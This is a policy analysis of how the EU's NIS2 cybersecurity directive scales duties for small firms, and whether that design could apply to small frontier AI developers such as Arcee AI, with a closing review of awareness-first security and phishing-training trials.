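# Cybersecurity rules for small organisations as a model for tiered safety duties on small frontier AI developers

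## What is a small frontier AI developer, and why look to cybersecurity law?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable yet built, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. The best-known developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are large companies. But a firm of a few dozen people can now raise the money, rent the chips and train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). If such a model is capable enough, people could misuse it to harm a great many others, but the firm can't staff a safety department like those at the largest laboratories.

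If lawmakers give the small firm the same duties as the largest ones, it may have to stop training models. But exempting it could let a dangerous model reach the public before anyone has tested it properly.

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors, already addresses a related problem. It exempts most small organisations, binds a few regardless of size, and scales the duties of the rest. *Proportionate Cybersecurity for Micro-SMEs* (Garrone, 2025) suggests an order for preventive steps in very small firms, starting with awareness of their own exposure. Whether any of this suits AI developers is an open question, because AI poses a different kind of danger.

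The relevant danger is capability risk, meaning harm to others from what a model can do or help someone do. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the risks legislators have in mind. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Testing for these takes specialists and time. The Code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days (four weeks) with a model before its release, and it expects independent outside evaluators for most new frontier models. By comparison, Arcee AI, a small American developer, needed 33 days for the whole main training run of its largest model.

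### Small developers in 2026

Arcee is a good first example. Mark McQuade founded the company in 2023, and at first it adapted other firms' models. In 2025, with $30 million in the bank, it decided to build its own from scratch. *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the company spent about $20 million on four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The largest, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters.

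Arcee AI had 30 people in January 2026, according to Bort (2026) in *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch*. AI Engineer's *Local Models* gives the same number for June, with 14 of them in research.

Reports differ on what the $20 million covered. The news site The Decoder attributed it to the single 33-day run. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, reported that Arcee's own figure covers the entire 2025 line-up, including salaries, computing, data and operations, in which case the model alone cost less than $20 million.

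Arcee's strongest model as of April 2026 was Trinity-Large-Thinking, a version built for reasoning and agent tasks. In a blog post that The Decoder quoted, Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, called it "on many axes" the strongest open model ever released outside China. But McQuade told Garfinkle that the company's goal is to catch up with China, which McQuade thinks trails the United States in closed models but not in open ones. So Arcee is near the frontier only on a generous reading. It is relevant here mainly because it shows how few people are now needed to build a large model.

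Arcee's finances changed quickly. In August 2026, 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article, quoted McQuade as saying almost every top-tier venture capital firm had turned the company down. Six weeks later, Arcee announced a new funding round. A source told Garfinkle the round was worth at least $150 million and valued Arcee at $1 billion before the new money.

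The figure of 30 people also needs a caveat, because Arcee had help from two other companies. The title page of *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) lists sixteen people from Arcee, seven from Prime Intellect, and a team from DatologyAI. Prime Intellect managed the cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips. DatologyAI curated all the text for the main training run and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it artificially (a token is a word or a piece of one). Any law that sorts developers by headcount would have to specify whether to count people at other companies who help build the model.

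Two other American start-ups, Reflection AI and Poolside, are also betting on open-weight models. Poolside released Laguna S 2.1, the latest version of its model family, in July 2026. 凤凰网科技 groups both companies with Arcee as new entrants in a field where some firms have struggled to find investors.

The venture capital firm a16z describes even smaller teams. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the investor Guido Appenzeller says a typical AI start-up may be seven people around a table, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. They spend much of their funding on computing power and have an "actually substantial" amount of it. Appenzeller thinks writing an impact report would slow such a team down considerably. Another company, which he does not name, reached annual sales of $500 million after about 15 months on the market, with only tens of employees.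 a16z invests in start-ups like these and lobbies for lighter rules on them, so it has an interest in stressing the burden. Still, its picture of tiny teams with a lot of computing power matches what Arcee has disclosed about itself.

### Three senses of "small"

Some small frontier AI developers have few staff, some have little revenue, and some use little computing power compared with the largest laboratories. A company can be small by one of these measures and large by another, so lawmakers who promise relief to "small developers" have to specify which measure they mean.

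The EU's general SME definition, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003), uses headcount as the main criterion and adds a financial test. The table combines the limits in the European Commission's *SME definition* with those for a newer category, the small mid-cap, from its *Definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025).

| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
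|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | under 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small | under 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized | under 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | under 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

The Commission added the last row because compliance duties jump when a firm outgrows the medium-sized limits. It calls this a "cliff-edge" that discourages growth.

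A firm has to meet the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits, which matters a lot for AI companies. Suppose a laboratory has seven employees, $100 million in the bank and no sales. Its balance sheet is far above the limit even for a medium-sized firm, but it counts as a microenterprise because its turnover is zero. Arcee may be in a similar position. Garfinkle's report of the funding round gives no revenue figure, but with 30 staff and a turnover of €10 million or less, Arcee would be a small enterprise under the EU definition, regardless of its valuation.

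Two more rules in the 2003 text have a similar effect. First, a firm that outgrows a limit keeps its old status until it has exceeded the limit for two accounting periods in a row, which is a long time in an industry where a start-up can go from nothing to $500 million in yearly sales in 15 months. Second, if an ordinary company holds between 25% and 50% of a firm, the firm has to add a matching share of that company's staff and finances to its own. A backer with 10,000 employees and a 30% stake would add 3,000 people to the count, while a venture capital company with the same stake would add nobody, as long as it doesn't control the firm. Two laboratories with identical models could therefore be classed differently because of who funded them.

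The Commission wrote the definition to direct support and lighter paperwork to the businesses that need them, and ignoring venture capital makes sense for that purpose. It didn't design the definition to identify which firms could do the most damage.

a16z prefers revenue as the measure. It argues that a company with substantial sales has a product in use and can afford lawyers, whereas a research team that has only raised money is not set up for compliance. California's AI safety law, SB 53, reserves its stricter tier for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As Kodama and Chen explain, the law applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above a certain amount of computing power, and its revenue test uses actual revenue from the previous calendar year. A yearly rate projected from recent sales doesn't count. a16z complains that its unnamed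 company, with tens of employees, would fall into the same category as Google, but that is true only if the company meets both the computing and revenue tests. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, also concedes in the same conversation that lawmakers could fairly expect a company with that much money to hire a general counsel.

The revenue test also errs in the other direction. A laboratory that has raised $150 million and sold nothing can pay for safety testing, but the test would class it with firms that have no money because it has no revenue.

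That leaves training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Lawmakers use it as a stand-in for capability, because models that take more computation to train tend to be more capable. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for every token of training text: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Trinity Large uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters on any one token, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens. That gives:

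6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This rough estimate, which covers only the main training run, is about an eighth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's strictest duties normally begin and a little over one-hundredth of California's 10²⁶ threshold. By this measure Arcee is also small, and Trinity Large would not count as a frontier model under either law on compute alone.

It would not take a much bigger company to change that. Appenzeller says that some start-ups spent $100 million on training within their first year. That is five times Arcee's $20 million, and at Arcee's prices it would buy around 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not far below the EU's line. (The real figure could well be higher, since part of Arcee's budget went on salaries.)

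Compute is also hard to count. Many start-ups take someone else's open model and train it further, and Appenzeller asks whether the original developer's operations should count towards the new model's total. The same question comes up when one model generates the training text for another, as happened with Trinity Large. The answer probably matters little for Arcee, because a generator with 13 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to produce 8 trillion tokens, which adds roughly a sixth to Trinity Large's total. But it could determine whether the law applies to a start-up that builds on a model from a much richer laboratory.

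Headcount gives some indication of how much paperwork a firm can handle, and revenue of what it can pay for. Compute is the only one of the three measures that reflects anything about the model, and it does so loosely.

### The proposal

Proportionality is the principle that a duty should be no heavier than the risk and the organisation's circumstances justify. Garrone treats it both as a limit that keeps regulation fair to those subject to it and as a design rule for matching the intensity of controls to an organisation's "capacity and exposure".

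The proposal for AI has two parts. The first is to scale a developer's safety duties to its size and exposure, as NIS2 does for cybersecurity, with some duties that apply to firms of any size. The second is that governments could offer small AI laboratories guidance and assistance, for example by helping them test their models. The NIS2 clauses reproduced in *Evaluating Organization Security* (2025) require member states to offer such support to small and medium-sized firms, in particular those outside the Directive's scope.

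The second part is to start with awareness, as Garrone advises policymakers: "awareness now; accountability and incident governance as capacity grows". For an AI developer, awareness would presumably mean finding out what its model can do before taking on heavier formal duties.

That last step is an inference. Garrone wrote about ordinary micro and small businesses that need to protect their own accounts, computers and data, and the paper does not discuss AI. Garrone also acknowledges that the model has not yet been empirically validated, even for those businesses. Nobody seems to have published a full account of how to apply it to AI developers.

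The main reason for doubt is that a small AI developer may have little capacity but high exposure. In an ordinary small business, the two tend to go together. A shop with five employees has little time for security, but it also has few systems to attack and few customers who depend on them, so a tier based on size roughly matches exposure too. An AI laboratory with thirty employees has about as much time for compliance as any other firm of thirty, but the harm its model could do depends on the model rather than the number of employees. If low capacity often occurs with high exposure, duties that shrink with the size of the firm would be lightest for some of the developers that most need checking.

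## How does NIS2 treat small organisations?

A similar problem arises in cybersecurity, because some very small firms run services that a great many people depend on. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, makes size the default test but adds exceptions for small firms whose failure would do serious damage to others.

Under NIS2, an 8-person firm that runs servers for the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, would get the strictest supervision. A 120-person firm that collects and treats waste would get lighter supervision, and a 40-person food wholesaler would probably fall outside the law altogether.

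NIS2 is a directive, so it binds firms only through national laws. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass those laws, and they may go further than the Directive requires. The Directive deals with security incidents, which are events that make data or services unavailable, expose them, or compromise their integrity or authenticity. It defines "risk" as the potential for loss or disruption from such an incident, considering both its likelihood and its scale.

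### The size cap

Under the 2016 directive that NIS2 replaced, each member state picked the operators it would regulate, and their choices differed widely. NIS2 therefore uses a single test for the whole EU, the size cap. In general, it covers firms that carry out an activity listed in its two annexes and are at least medium-sized under the EU's SME definition. Annex I lists eleven "sectors of high criticality", such as energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure. Annex II adds seven more sectors, including food, waste management, chemicals and research.

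A firm reaches the cap when it has 50 staff, or when its turnover and balance sheet total both exceed €10 million.

The waste company has 120 staff, so NIS2 covers it regardless of its finances, provided waste management is its main business. Whether NIS2 covers the food distributor depends on its accounts. With 40 staff, it would reach a turnover of €10 million with sales of €250,000 per person, which is plausible for a wholesaler. But it still counts as small if its balance sheet total is €10 million or less. NIS2 could therefore cover a distributor that owns its warehouse but not one with the same staff and sales that rents.

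(It is also unclear whether a pure distributor belongs to the listed sector at all. Annex II refers to food businesses engaged in "wholesale distribution and industrial production and processing", which could mean that a firm has to do all of these things.)

Ownership can also affect whether a firm counts as small, because the SME definition may add part of an owner's staff and finances to the firm's own. But NIS2 lets member states disregard the owners if the firm's computer systems and services are independent of theirs and its own figures fall below the cap. NIS2 also drops the SME definition's rule that a firm normally can't be an SME if public bodies control a quarter or more of it, so a small waterworks owned by a town still counts as small.

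### Exceptions that apply at any size

NIS2 covers some firms regardless of size because of the service they provide. They include public telecoms providers, trust service providers (which issue things like certificates for electronic signatures), registries for top-level domains such as .fr, companies that register domain names for customers, and DNS providers. The 8-person firm is in this group, so it is covered without anyone having to assess how important it is.

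Other exceptions depend on what would happen if the service failed. NIS2 applies to a firm of any size in a listed sector if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The firm is the only provider in a member state of a service that is essential to critical social or economic activities.
- Disruption of its service could significantly affect public safety, public security or public health.
- Disruption could cause a significant systemic risk, especially one that crosses borders.
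- The firm is critical because of its particular importance, nationally or regionally, to its own sector or to others that depend on it.

Each member state must identify the firms that meet these conditions. For example, if the 40-person distributor supplied nearly all the food for a group of islands, a government could bring it under NIS2 because of its regional importance. NIS2 also covers firms of any size that member states identify as critical under a companion directive on the resilience of critical entities.

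These conditions are the part of NIS2 closest to what a law on small AI developers would need, because they are based on harm to other people, regardless of headcount. But they apply only within the listed sectors, so a new kind of risky business stays outside until lawmakers add it to an annex. They also depend on a government noticing the firm. Member states must update their lists of covered entities at least every two years, which might be too slow for an industry where a start-up can become important in months.

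NIS2 has no category for AI developers. An AI laboratory might count as a "research organisation" under Annex II if its primary goal is applied research or experimental development that it intends to exploit commercially. But a laboratory with 30 staff would usually fall below the size cap, and a larger one would have to secure only its own systems and services. NIS2 would not require it to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

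### Essential and important entities

NIS2 divides most of the organisations it covers into "essential" and "important" entities. Essential entities include large firms in Annex I sectors, DNS providers and top-level domain registries of any size, and a few other groups, such as central government bodies. Most other covered firms are important entities, including medium-sized and large firms in Annex II sectors. When a member state identifies a firm because of the damage its failure could cause, it can put the firm in either category.

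Essential and important entities have the same basic security duties under NIS2, but authorities supervise them differently. They can check an essential entity before anything has gone wrong, through random inspections and regular audits. They supervise an important entity only when they have evidence or another indication that it may be breaking the rules, which could come from another authority, a member of the public or a news report. Important entities also don't have to document their compliance systematically, which probably saves a small firm a good deal of work.

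In both categories, the firm normally pays for a targeted security audit by an independent body. As a last resort, the authorities can seek to have the chief executive of an essential entity temporarily banned from managing it.

Member states must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. For small firms, the fixed amount is the higher one. If the DNS provider has a turnover of €2 million, 2% is only €40,000, so its maximum fine must be at least €10 million, five times its annual sales. Authorities must keep actual fines proportionate and consider the circumstances of each case. The Directive's list of factors they must weigh includes intent, damage and cooperation, but not the firm's size.

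### Ten measures, scaled to the firm

Every essential or important entity must take at least ten kinds of security measure:

- policies on risk analysis and the security of information systems
- incident handling
- backups, disaster recovery and crisis management
- supply chain security, including the firm's dealings with direct suppliers
- security in buying, developing and maintaining systems, including the handling of vulnerabilities
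- procedures for checking whether the measures work
- basic cyber hygiene (such as installing updates promptly) and staff training
- policies on cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption
- staff security, access control and management of the firm's equipment and data
- multi-factor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate

The firm's management must approve the measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold managers liable for breaches.

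The list of required measures is the same for a firm of 8 as for one of 8,000, but how much a firm must do under each heading depends on what is proportionate. Under Article 21, this is judged by the firm's size and exposure to risk, the likelihood and severity of incidents (including their effects on society and the economy), the state of the art, and the cost of the measures. A small waste company might need a tested backup and a short written plan, while a national electricity company would need a second control centre.

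Size is therefore only one of several factors, and the others can outweigh it. The DNS provider's staff of 8 is a reason for simpler procedures, but a failure could make thousands of websites unreachable, which is a reason for stronger ones. The Directive gives no formula for balancing the two.

NIS2 also doesn't specify which of the ten measures a firm should start with. This matters much more to a firm with one part-time administrator than to a company with a security team. Garrone's awareness-first ordering is meant to fill this gap.

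### When a firm is too small to comply

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) turns the ten measures into detailed technical requirements for DNS providers and certain other digital businesses, such as cloud providers, online marketplaces and trust service providers. It doesn't bind the food distributor or the waste company.

The Regulation also allows a firm that is too small to carry out a requirement to use a compensating measure, meaning a different measure that achieves the same purpose. The European Commission gives the example of separating conflicting duties, so that the person who makes a change to a system isn't the one who checks it. A firm with very few staff may have nobody else available, so its management can supervise that work closely instead, or the firm can monitor and log more of what happens on its systems.

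Some requirements apply only "where appropriate", "where applicable" or "to the extent feasible". A firm may leave out one of these requirements if it decides the requirement doesn't suit its situation, but it must clearly document its reasons. An inspector can then check them. The firm can also hand security roles to an outside contractor, and authorities may take into account how much time it needs to implement the requirements.

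None of this is a general exemption. A compensating measure must still achieve the purpose of the original requirement, and a firm can't skip a requirement merely because it is expensive. The general permission to use compensating measures also has a weaker legal basis than the duty to document reasons. The duty is in an article of the Regulation, while the permission is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides how courts and authorities interpret the articles but doesn't create rights of its own.

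This part of the system looks the easiest to adapt to AI, because it separates the purpose of a duty from the method of meeting it. A small developer could ask an outside body to run a test that a large developer would run itself. But this works only if someone can judge whether the substitute achieves the same purpose, which is easier for access logs than for a test of dangerous capabilities.

### Reporting an incident

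An essential or important entity must report every significant incident in stages. It must send an early warning without undue delay, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. The warning covers only whether the entity suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the entity must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. It must submit a final report, with the likely cause and the remedies, within a month of that notification. If the incident is still ongoing then, the entity sends a progress report and submits the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

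These deadlines are the same for firms of every size. An 8-person firm with nobody on duty at night has the same 24 hours to send an early warning as a national telecoms company. The warning is short, which makes the deadline easier to meet. For the digital businesses under the Regulation, the 24 hours begin only once the firm has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred.

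Reporting also gives the firm access to help. The national incident response team should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and must offer advice and technical support if the firm asks for them. For a firm without security specialists, this help could outweigh the burden of reporting. Reporting an incident must not in itself increase the firm's liability.

The threshold for reporting does depend on size, but it is lower for small firms. For the digital businesses that the Regulation covers, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower:

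threshold = min(€500,000, 5% × annual turnover)

If the DNS provider has a turnover of €2 million, it has to report any loss above €100,000, which is 5% of its turnover. The 5% limit reaches €500,000 at a turnover of €10 million, which is also the turnover limit for a small enterprise. Above that turnover, the threshold stays at €500,000. A firm with a turnover of €200 million doesn't have to report a loss of €400,000 under this test, but the 8-person firm has to report one of €110,000.

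This makes sense as a way to tell when a provider is in serious trouble, because a loss of €110,000 could threaten a firm with €2 million in sales, but it is less suitable as a measure of harm to others.

Other tests are based on the effects on the service and on people outside the firm. For instance, an incident is significant if it could cause someone's death. A DNS provider has to report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, however small the financial loss, or if its average response time exceeds 10 seconds for more than an hour. There is an exception for configuration mistakes that affect fewer than 1,000 domain names and no more than 1% of those the firm manages. If the 8-person firm manages 20,000 names, the exception covers at most 200.

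The waste company has to apply the Directive's looser definition instead, under which an incident is significant if it could severely disrupt the company's services, cause the company severe financial loss, or do considerable damage to others.

### Help for firms outside the law

A small food distributor has no duties under NIS2, but member states have to support firms like it through their national cybersecurity strategies. Under Recital 13, governments should also try to help excluded organisations achieve a high level of security through equivalent measures. The European Commission has to make sure that small firms get guidance, including on whether NIS2 applies to them.

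These are duties on governments, and a small firm can't use them to demand a particular service. The Directive sets no budget and no minimum amount of help. It lets firms outside its scope voluntarily report incidents and near misses without taking on extra obligations, though the authorities may deal with compulsory reports first.

The table shows how the current rules apply to the three firms. It assumes that the food distributor counts as small based on its accounts and that no government has identified it as critical.

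| | 8-person DNS provider | 40-person food distributor | 120-person waste company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position under NIS2 | Essential entity | Outside | Important entity |
| Reason | Type of service | Below the size cap | At least medium-sized, in a listed sector |
| Supervision | Before and after a suspected breach | None | After a suspected breach |
| Security measures | All ten, with detailed EU requirements | Voluntary | All ten |
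| Incident reports | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | Voluntary | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month |
| Minimum level for the maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover | None | €7 million or 1.4% of turnover |

### The proposed changes of 2026

The 8-person DNS provider may not stay in the top tier. In January 2026, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive amending Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2026) recommended applying the ordinary size cap to DNS providers. Micro and small providers like this one would then go from the strictest category to having no duties under NIS2, unless a member state identified them as critical for another reason.

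The European Commission justifies this change by its wider goal of cutting administrative costs by 25% overall and by 35% for SMEs. In the recital explaining the change, it does not argue that small DNS providers matter less than lawmakers thought in 2022. A similar rule for AI would probably face the same pressure, because obligations on very small firms are an obvious target when a government wants to reduce paperwork.

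The proposal would also add a category to NIS2 for small mid-caps, firms with fewer than 750 staff that also get some relief under the AI Act. Currently, a firm in an Annex I sector generally becomes an essential entity when it outgrows the medium-sized limits. Under the proposal, it would usually remain an important entity until it outgrew the small mid-cap limits. None of the three imaginary firms would benefit, since the waste company is already an important entity.

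Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, a law firm's summary of the proposal, explains that this would mainly change supervision and leave the core security duties unchanged. The firms would face fewer audits and lower maximum fines.

According to the law firm, the Commission estimates that about 29,000 companies would save on compliance, of which about 22,500 are small mid-caps. EUbusiness puts the total at 28,700, including 6,200 micro and small firms. These two groups seem to account for the whole estimate, since 6,200 and 22,500 add up to 28,700. Small mid-caps, which are larger than SMEs, therefore make up more than three-quarters of the firms that would benefit.

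The Commission still wants NIS2 to cover some organisations of any size. It proposes adding providers of European Digital Identity Wallets, which people will use to prove who they are online, because an incident at one provider could affect a great many people and services. It would also limit NIS2's coverage of electricity producers to those with more than 1 megawatt of generating capacity. This threshold is roughly comparable to the compute thresholds in AI law because it measures equipment rather than company size. But producers above it would still have to meet the size cap to be covered.

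As of May 2026, the proposal was still at an early stage. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026), member states had spent their first months on the larger regulation in the same package, a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, and would start reviewing the NIS2 changes at the end of May. The European Parliament had appointed Markéta Gregorová, a Green member, to lead its work on the proposal.

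Parliament's provisional timetable had a committee vote on the Cybersecurity Act revision in January 2027 and a full Parliament vote in March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*). Member states would have twelve months after the NIS2 changes take effect to write them into national law. If those changes follow the same timetable, the 8-person DNS provider would probably remain an essential entity until at least spring 2028.

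A separate package, the Digital Omnibus, would let firms report incidents through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This could help a small firm that has to report the same attack under several laws. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) confirms that the package includes a new approach to reporting cybersecurity and data incidents. It isn't law yet either. Member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news article.

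### How firms are coping

There is little direct evidence on how well small firms manage under NIS2, partly because the rules arrived late. Morrison Foerster reports that many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for national laws, and that some still had none when the law firm wrote its summary in 2026. Firms there couldn't be sure exactly what they would have to do. Differences between the national laws that did pass created further uncertainty, and the Commission has acknowledged that some firms faced disproportionate burdens.

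The best-documented problem is the paperwork suppliers face. Covered firms have to consider the security of their direct suppliers, so many send them long questionnaires. The European Commission reports that these come in many formats and that suppliers often have to give the same information again, which can be a significant burden. It plans guidelines on how much detail customers should request, partly to stop them from passing their own obligations on to firms the law doesn't cover.

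The food distributor could easily end up in this position. If it supplies three hospitals that NIS2 covers, it might have to fill in three different questionnaires about its computer systems, even though the law exempts it. It would then have some of the paperwork of a regulated firm without an incident response team obliged to help it. A size cap removes a firm's legal duties, but customers can still make similar demands in their contracts.

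This evidence is mostly about cost. The Commission's figure of 28,700 is an estimate of how many firms would save money under its proposal. It doesn't show how many firms comply now, whether the ten measures have prevented incidents at small firms, or how often those firms use compensating measures. Anyone copying the system for AI therefore has a detailed legal design but very little data on its results. The Commission must review NIS2 by 17 October 2027 and specifically assess whether firm size is a relevant criterion.

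## What is awareness-first governance, and does it work?

Under awareness-first governance, Garrone's model for very small firms, a firm first finds out what computers, accounts and data it has and how an attacker could reach them. It then adds cheap habits and settings, and takes on formal duties, such as naming a responsible officer, once it has the capacity.

The order matters because a very small firm may never get beyond the first few steps. If those steps do little, the firm has wasted most of the time it had for security. Garrone puts staff training second, ahead of every technical control, but in several large trials the most common kind of staff training helped very little or not at all.

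### Where the model comes from

Garrone, of the University of Milano-Bicocca, volunteered on Squad 2025, an EU initiative with a component called "Small Businesses, Strong Defences". The paper is Garrone's own work, not an official product of the project.

Garrone built the model in two stages. In the first, which drew on practice, people on the project developed preventive measures for very small firms and revised them several times. Garrone observed that awareness kept turning out to be the best place to start, and the other six steps followed from that. In the second stage, Garrone compared each step with the NIS2 articles on security measures, supply chains and incident reporting, with ISO/IEC 27005 (an international standard on managing information security risks), and with guidance from the EU agency ENISA.

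The comparison with the law can show that the steps fit NIS2, but not that they prevent attacks or come in the right order. The case for the order therefore rests on the first stage, but Garrone doesn't report how many firms took part, what they changed, or whether they had fewer incidents afterwards. Garrone writes that people in an EU operational setting accepted the framework conceptually, but reports no empirical validation and calls for field studies of adoption, cost-effectiveness and risk reduction.

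### The seven steps

Garrone describes each step in a few words. The last column of the table adds an example for an imaginary accounting firm with ten staff.

| Step | What Garrone lists | What the accounting firm might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness and visibility | Mapping of assets and users, simple risk identification | List every laptop, phone and online account, who can log in to each, and which ones hold clients' tax records |
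| 2. Human behaviour | Phishing hygiene, policy nudges, basic training | Spend an hour on fake invoices, and agree to confirm any change of bank details by phone |
| 3. Access control | Multi-factor authentication, least privilege, care with passwords | Require a second proof of identity for email and accounting software, and remove administrator rights from people who don't need them |
| 4. System hygiene | Updates, removal of unneeded software, secure settings | Switch on automatic updates and uninstall old programs |
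| 5. Data protection | Encryption, permissions | Encrypt the laptops, and limit payroll files to the two people who use them |
| 6. Detection and response | Checks for anomalies, an escalation checklist | Turn on alerts for unusual logins, and write one page on whom to call |
| 7. Continuous review | Self-assessment, drills, supplier checks | Once a year, update the list from step 1, rehearse an attack, and ask the IT contractor about its own security |

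None of this requires a security specialist on the staff, and much of it consists of changing settings once.

Elsewhere in the paper, Garrone gives a shorter list of what a very small firm should do early: awareness, multi-factor authentication, software updates, backups and simple incident checklists. Garrone cites economic models of security spending to claim that these measures bring the largest reduction in exposure "per euro invested", but doesn't measure their costs or effects. The seven steps in Garrone's table leave out backups, so a firm that followed the table literally could encrypt all its files and have no second copy of them.

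### What the model leaves uncovered

Garrone is clear that a firm could complete all seven steps and still break the law. To comply with NIS2, it would also have to appoint an accountable security officer, set up a process for reporting incidents on time, and put clauses on security risks into its contracts with suppliers. (Garrone gives the reporting deadlines as "24/72/30-hour", which looks like a slip, because the final report is due after a month.)

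According to Garrone, a firm under the more detailed Implementing Regulation would also need a short "Statement of Applicability", which records how the firm has kept its controls proportionate. It would also need criteria for deciding which incidents are significant.

The seven steps also don't cover everything in other EU rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to test their systems and assess their critical suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with the security of digital products, but the seven steps cover only the user's side, so Garrone recommends guidance on choosing suppliers. Under the EU's plan for hospitals, a healthcare provider would also have to coordinate with ENISA's support centre and national response teams.

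Many of the missing duties make a firm answerable to somebody else. The accounting firm could do everything in the table without telling anyone that an attacker had copied its clients' tax records. NIS2 doesn't let a covered firm, such as the 8-person DNS provider, postpone these duties until it has grown. Garrone's sequence can help a covered firm decide what to work on first, but only a firm outside the law can postpone the formal duties.

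### Two meanings of awareness

Garrone uses "awareness" to mean both a firm's knowledge of its own systems and exposure, which is step 1, and its staff's knowledge of threats, which comes from the training in step 2.

Garrone sometimes uses "awareness" to mean staff training and sometimes to mean knowledge of the firm's own systems. To show that small firms lack awareness, Garrone cites a Eurobarometer survey in which only about a fifth of small and medium-sized firms had trained their staff in the previous year. But Garrone also calls awareness a prerequisite for every later control, which is plausible only in the second sense. The accounting firm has to know that a server exists before it can update it, but it can turn on automatic updates without training its staff.

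NIS2 puts risk analysis and staff training under separate measures and doesn't tell firms to start with training. The NIS2 clauses in *Evaluating Organization Security* also require member states to adopt policies that promote awareness among citizens and organisations, and an EU report has to assess the general level of awareness in small and medium-sized firms. These provisions fit Garrone's advice to national programmes better than they fit the idea that each firm should begin with training.

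No controlled trial seems to have tested whether making an inventory of systems reduces attacks on small firms. Staff training has much better evidence, at least for phishing.

### Trials of phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into clicking on a harmful link, opening an attachment or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones as a test. Anyone who clicks sees a web page that explains the mistake and gives advice. Researchers call this embedded training.

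Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. Employees in four groups saw some version of a training page when they clicked, and those in the control group saw only an error message.

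On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a 9.5% reduction in the odds of a click. The difference was statistically significant, but the content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

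A ten-person firm should care most about the chance that at least one person clicks, because a single stolen password may be enough for an attacker. If each person clicks independently with probability *p*, then:

chance of at least one click = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

Based on the trial's averages, staff clicked on roughly 14% of fake emails without training and 12.3% with it. In a firm of ten, the chance that at least one person clicks on a given fake email would fall from about 78% to about 73%.

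UC San Diego Health also requires an annual security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked. People who had finished the course within the past month did about as well as people who were overdue to repeat it. This evidence is weaker than the trial's because everyone had to take the course, which left no untrained group for comparison.

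One likely reason for the poor results is that few employees read the material. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later. But they chose to finish it, so they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because employees who finished a non-interactive page did no better afterwards. Each additional non-interactive page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

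An earlier trial had a worse result for training. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) describe a 15-month trial at a company of more than 56,000 people, which sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half of the participants saw a voluntary training page after falling for an email. That half clicked 16% more often than the other half (3,593 clicks against 3,087) and took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, 27% more often. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given employees a false sense of security, and stress that the result applies to this way of delivering training.

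The same trial tested a technical alternative. A third of the participants saw a short warning above each fake email, marking it as suspicious. Another third saw a longer warning with reasons, and the rest saw none. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times. Short warnings cut this by 64%, to 1,427 clicks. The longer warnings led to 1,289 clicks, which isn't significantly fewer than with the short ones.

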